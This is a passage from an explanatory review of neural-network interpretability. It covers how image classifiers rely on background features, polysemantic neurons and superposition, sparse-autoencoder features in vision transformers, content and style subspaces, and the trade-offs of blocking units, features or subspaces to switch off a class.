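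They then tested whether the network uses these background features. They used an image generator to make pictures that contained the features but no ox, and compared the ox logits of these pictures with those of real ox pictures. The logits easily separated the two groups when each generated picture had only one background feature (AUROC above 0.98). The AUROC fell to 0.91 when the generated pictures combined a person, a cart and palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.

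This test changes what the picture shows and measures how the answer changes, which provides evidence that a class label can't. It confirms that the network uses the background. But Dreyer and colleagues did not remove the neurons they had labelled during this test, so it doesn't confirm that the network uses the background through those neurons.

Such reasons seem to be common. Among 26 other ImageNet classes, Dreyer and colleagues found none whose important neurons all matched valid concepts. For example, snow contributed to "shovel" and a child to "screwdriver". However, the labels can be unreliable. They come from the images that activate a neuron most, which can be misleading, as the Monarch butterfly neuron in AlexNet showed. They also depend on which phrases someone thought to include.

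### What a class-specific filter adds

Dreyer and colleagues compared how two ResNet-50s, one trained more extensively than the other, recognize the komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The less trained network used a neuron for mop-like features to recognize both "komondor" and "mop". The other had learned a neuron specific to the komondor class.

The shared neuron explains the decision better, because it corresponds to a visible feature and suggests that the network might confuse the dog with a mop. The class-specific neuron would probably be better for switching the class off, because blocking the shared one could also harm recognition of the class "mop". The same problem would arise with the palm tree neuron in the ox example, which also contributes to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks".

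A class-specific filter can still be a useful place to start an explanation, because it shows where the network has combined the evidence for a class. One can then work backwards to the features that activated the filter. Working backwards requires intermediate parts with meanings of their own, and researchers disagree about whether single filters and neurons are the right parts to look at.

### Units with several meanings

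Labelling a neuron assumes that it has one meaning. In the ox analysis, neuron 179 is labelled "long fur" in one place and "Indian person" in another. One of these may be a misprint, but researchers have found many units, which they call polysemantic, that respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that some units must then respond to more than one feature.

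Suppose a layer has two numbers but stores three features as directions: "plane" as (1, 0), "bird" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "ship" as (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by the feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. A picture of a bird produces (−0.5, 0.87). The products add up to 1 for "bird" and −0.5 for both "plane" and "ship", so the readings for "plane" and "ship" become 0.

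Two numbers can therefore represent three features without errors, as long as only one feature is present at a time. If a picture shows both a plane and a bird, the numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87) and both readings drop to 0.5, so packing works best for features that rarely occur together. Neither number has a definite meaning on its own, because the first changes with all three features and the second with two.

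Superposition isn't the only possible cause. A network with plenty of units can still spread each feature over several of them, or the things that activate a unit may have something in common that nobody has noticed.

### Learned features in vision transformers

If units mix features, one can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of small network that Melander and colleagues used to find modes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three vision transformers, layer by layer. Each one turns a token's list of numbers $x$ into a list of features $z$ and then rebuilds the token from them:

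$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible without using class labels.

To compare these features with raw neurons, the study drew 640 examples per layer at random from both. Raters saw the images and patches that activated each example most, without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron, and scored it as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). The study's researchers did the rating first, followed by 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated the learned features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

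The features also accounted for the network's decisions better than neurons did. For 1,500 ImageNet images, the study selected the features or neurons that mattered most to the correct class, fixed the rest at their typical values, and measured how much of the class's logit remained. In the transformer trained on class labels, an average of 94.1% remained for features and 61.4% for neurons across selections of different sizes. Random selections gave 30.2% and 24.9%, respectively.

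These results aren't evidence against all neurons, however. The "neurons" here appear to be the individual numbers in the residual stream. No activation function acts on those numbers one at a time, so there is little reason for each one to have its own meaning. The hidden neurons of a feed-forward stage, or filters followed by a ReLU, might have done better in the same comparison.

Tracing these features back through the layers can help explain why the network chose a label. In one picture of a Granny Smith apple, layers 0 to 5 mostly contained features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appeared and dominated the final decision. That feature alone only restates the label, but together with the earlier ones it supports the explanation that the network detected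 something green and round.

The same method also revealed a misleading feature. In a picture of a freight car, the feature for "freight car" drew on a feature for graffiti as well as features for wheels and containers. The study removed misleading features of this kind from seven ImageNet classes and measured how well the network then separated pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading feature. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that searches all the training images of each class reached 0.917, so removing a feature found in a single image achieved about four-fifths of that improvement.

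### Subspaces that single neurons do not show

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for components larger than features. They ask whether a layer contains separate subspaces, each a set of directions that serves one function, even if every neuron takes part in several.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents an image's content along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its style along (0.8, −0.6). Content of strength 5 produces the outputs (3, 4), and style of strength 5 produces (4, −3). Both neurons respond to both, so neither looks specialised. But the two directions are at right angles, so a rotation gives one number for content and another for style.

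Saha and colleagues tested this on Swin-Base, a vision transformer, using pictures of many scenes, each rendered in many artistic styles. They trained a matrix $Q$ that turns the layer's numbers $h$ into

$$Qh = [z_{\text{content}},\ z_{\text{style}},\ z_{\text{rest}}]$$

so that pictures of the same scene are close together in the content part and pictures in the same style are close together in the style part. They allowed three kinds of matrix. The strictest only sorts the neurons into groups. A rotation can also mix them, and a general invertible matrix can stretch and skew the space as well, within limits.

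The style and content ratios compare each test picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style part with its 99 nearest neighbours in the content part. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style as the picture in the style part, divided by that share in the content part. The content ratio is the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Matrix | Style ratio | Content ratio |
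|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General invertible matrix | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Sorting the neurons hardly separated content from style, while more flexible matrices separated them well. Other vision models gave similar results, except for ResNets, where style retrieval was weak with every matrix tested.

Saha and colleagues tested removal only in small recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks, not in a vision model. In one type of network, removing subspaces damaged one task without harming the other, but removing selected neurons did not. For image classifiers, the evidence shows that content and style information can be separated, but it doesn't show that blocking one subspace would leave the other function intact. Planes and birds are both content, so separating content from style also doesn't imply that they have separate subspaces.

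### The case for single neurons

Cammarata argues that the early evidence for superposition was misleading. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last-layer neurons seemed interpretable. Architectural changes that kept the model's size and training data the same made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret, by Cammarata's count.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a large network had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks dealt with a shortage of units by packing unrelated features together, the smaller networks should have had more neurons that each responded to unrelated things. According to Africa's summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), layers squeezed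 down to very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

A neuron in the original InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars was once a standard example of a polysemantic unit. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron, like the wheel filter, detects a single feature that is useful for recognising several classes.

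Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's article, he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

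How many neurons count as interpretable also depends on how many of their weak activations one includes. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but notes that the figure changes with this choice. The label of AlexNet's Monarch neuron depends on it too.

Later work on language models suggests that readable neurons don't guarantee short explanations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each word or word piece to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. A complete list of the neurons behind one prediction would be far too long to read,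 even if each neuron had a clear label.

Even when individual neurons are easy to interpret, changing one may not be enough to change a model's decision. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, but making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Image classifiers have the same kind of redundancy.

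The blind ratings conflict less with Cammarata's case than they appear to, because the two concern different units. The ratings covered numbers in the residual stream, while Cammarata's case is based on neurons and filters that each have their own activation function. A blind comparison of the improved InceptionV1's neurons with sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer would test the disagreement more directly.

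### Blocking a unit, a feature or a subspace

The choice of piece also matters for switching off a class, as the layer with two numbers and three features shows. One way to switch off "bird" is to set the second number to zero, since birds affect it strongly. Another is to remove the whole bird direction $v$ from every picture by replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$. A third is to subtract the bird feature only when its reading is positive, as a sparse autoencoder allows. The table gives the readings for "plane", "bird" and "ship", in that order.

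| Switch | Picture of a plane | Picture of a bird | Picture of a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Zero the second number | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Remove the bird direction | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Subtract the bird feature | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Blocking the unit leaves a trace of "bird" and makes birds and ships indistinguishable. Removing the direction erases "bird" but weakens the other two features, because their directions overlap with it. Subtracting the feature does no harm, but the example is ideal because only one feature is present and its exact direction is known. If the three directions were at right angles, removing the "bird" direction would do no harm either. If each feature had its own unit, as Cammarata's view suggests for well-designed networks, blocking the unit would be enough.

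Blocking units is the simplest option because it requires only a list of filters or neurons, but it may be too coarse for a small network. If one neuron covers all kinds of car, blocking it to turn off sports cars also affects taxis.

Removing a subspace is a fixed linear operation, so one can often build it into the weights of the next layer. But finding the subspace for a class would require labelled images. A direction trained to separate planes from everything else is a linear probe. Like a plane filter, it doesn't show which features of the picture it relies on, which limits its value as an explanation.

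Switching off a learned feature requires running its autoencoder alongside the classifier to detect when the feature is active. The autoencoders in the vision transformer study also left up to 15% of the variation in the residual stream unexplained. Keeping this remainder protects the other classes but may preserve information about the target class. However, features allow more selective changes. Blocking the Granny Smith feature might switch off that class, while blocking the graffiti feature keeps the "freight car" class but makes the network rely on better evidence for it.

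Blocking a class's neurons can also harm other classes, and which ones it harms could help show which view fits a given network. If neurons group related things, the harm should fall mainly on classes that resemble the target, as Pochinkov and colleagues found when they removed neurons for superclasses such as fish. If the network packs unrelated features together, some of the harmed classes should have nothing visible in common with the target. Class names alone aren't enough to judge this, because classes with unrelated names can share a visible feature, as "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl" do in Abbasi-Asl and Yu's example of a curve filter for both.
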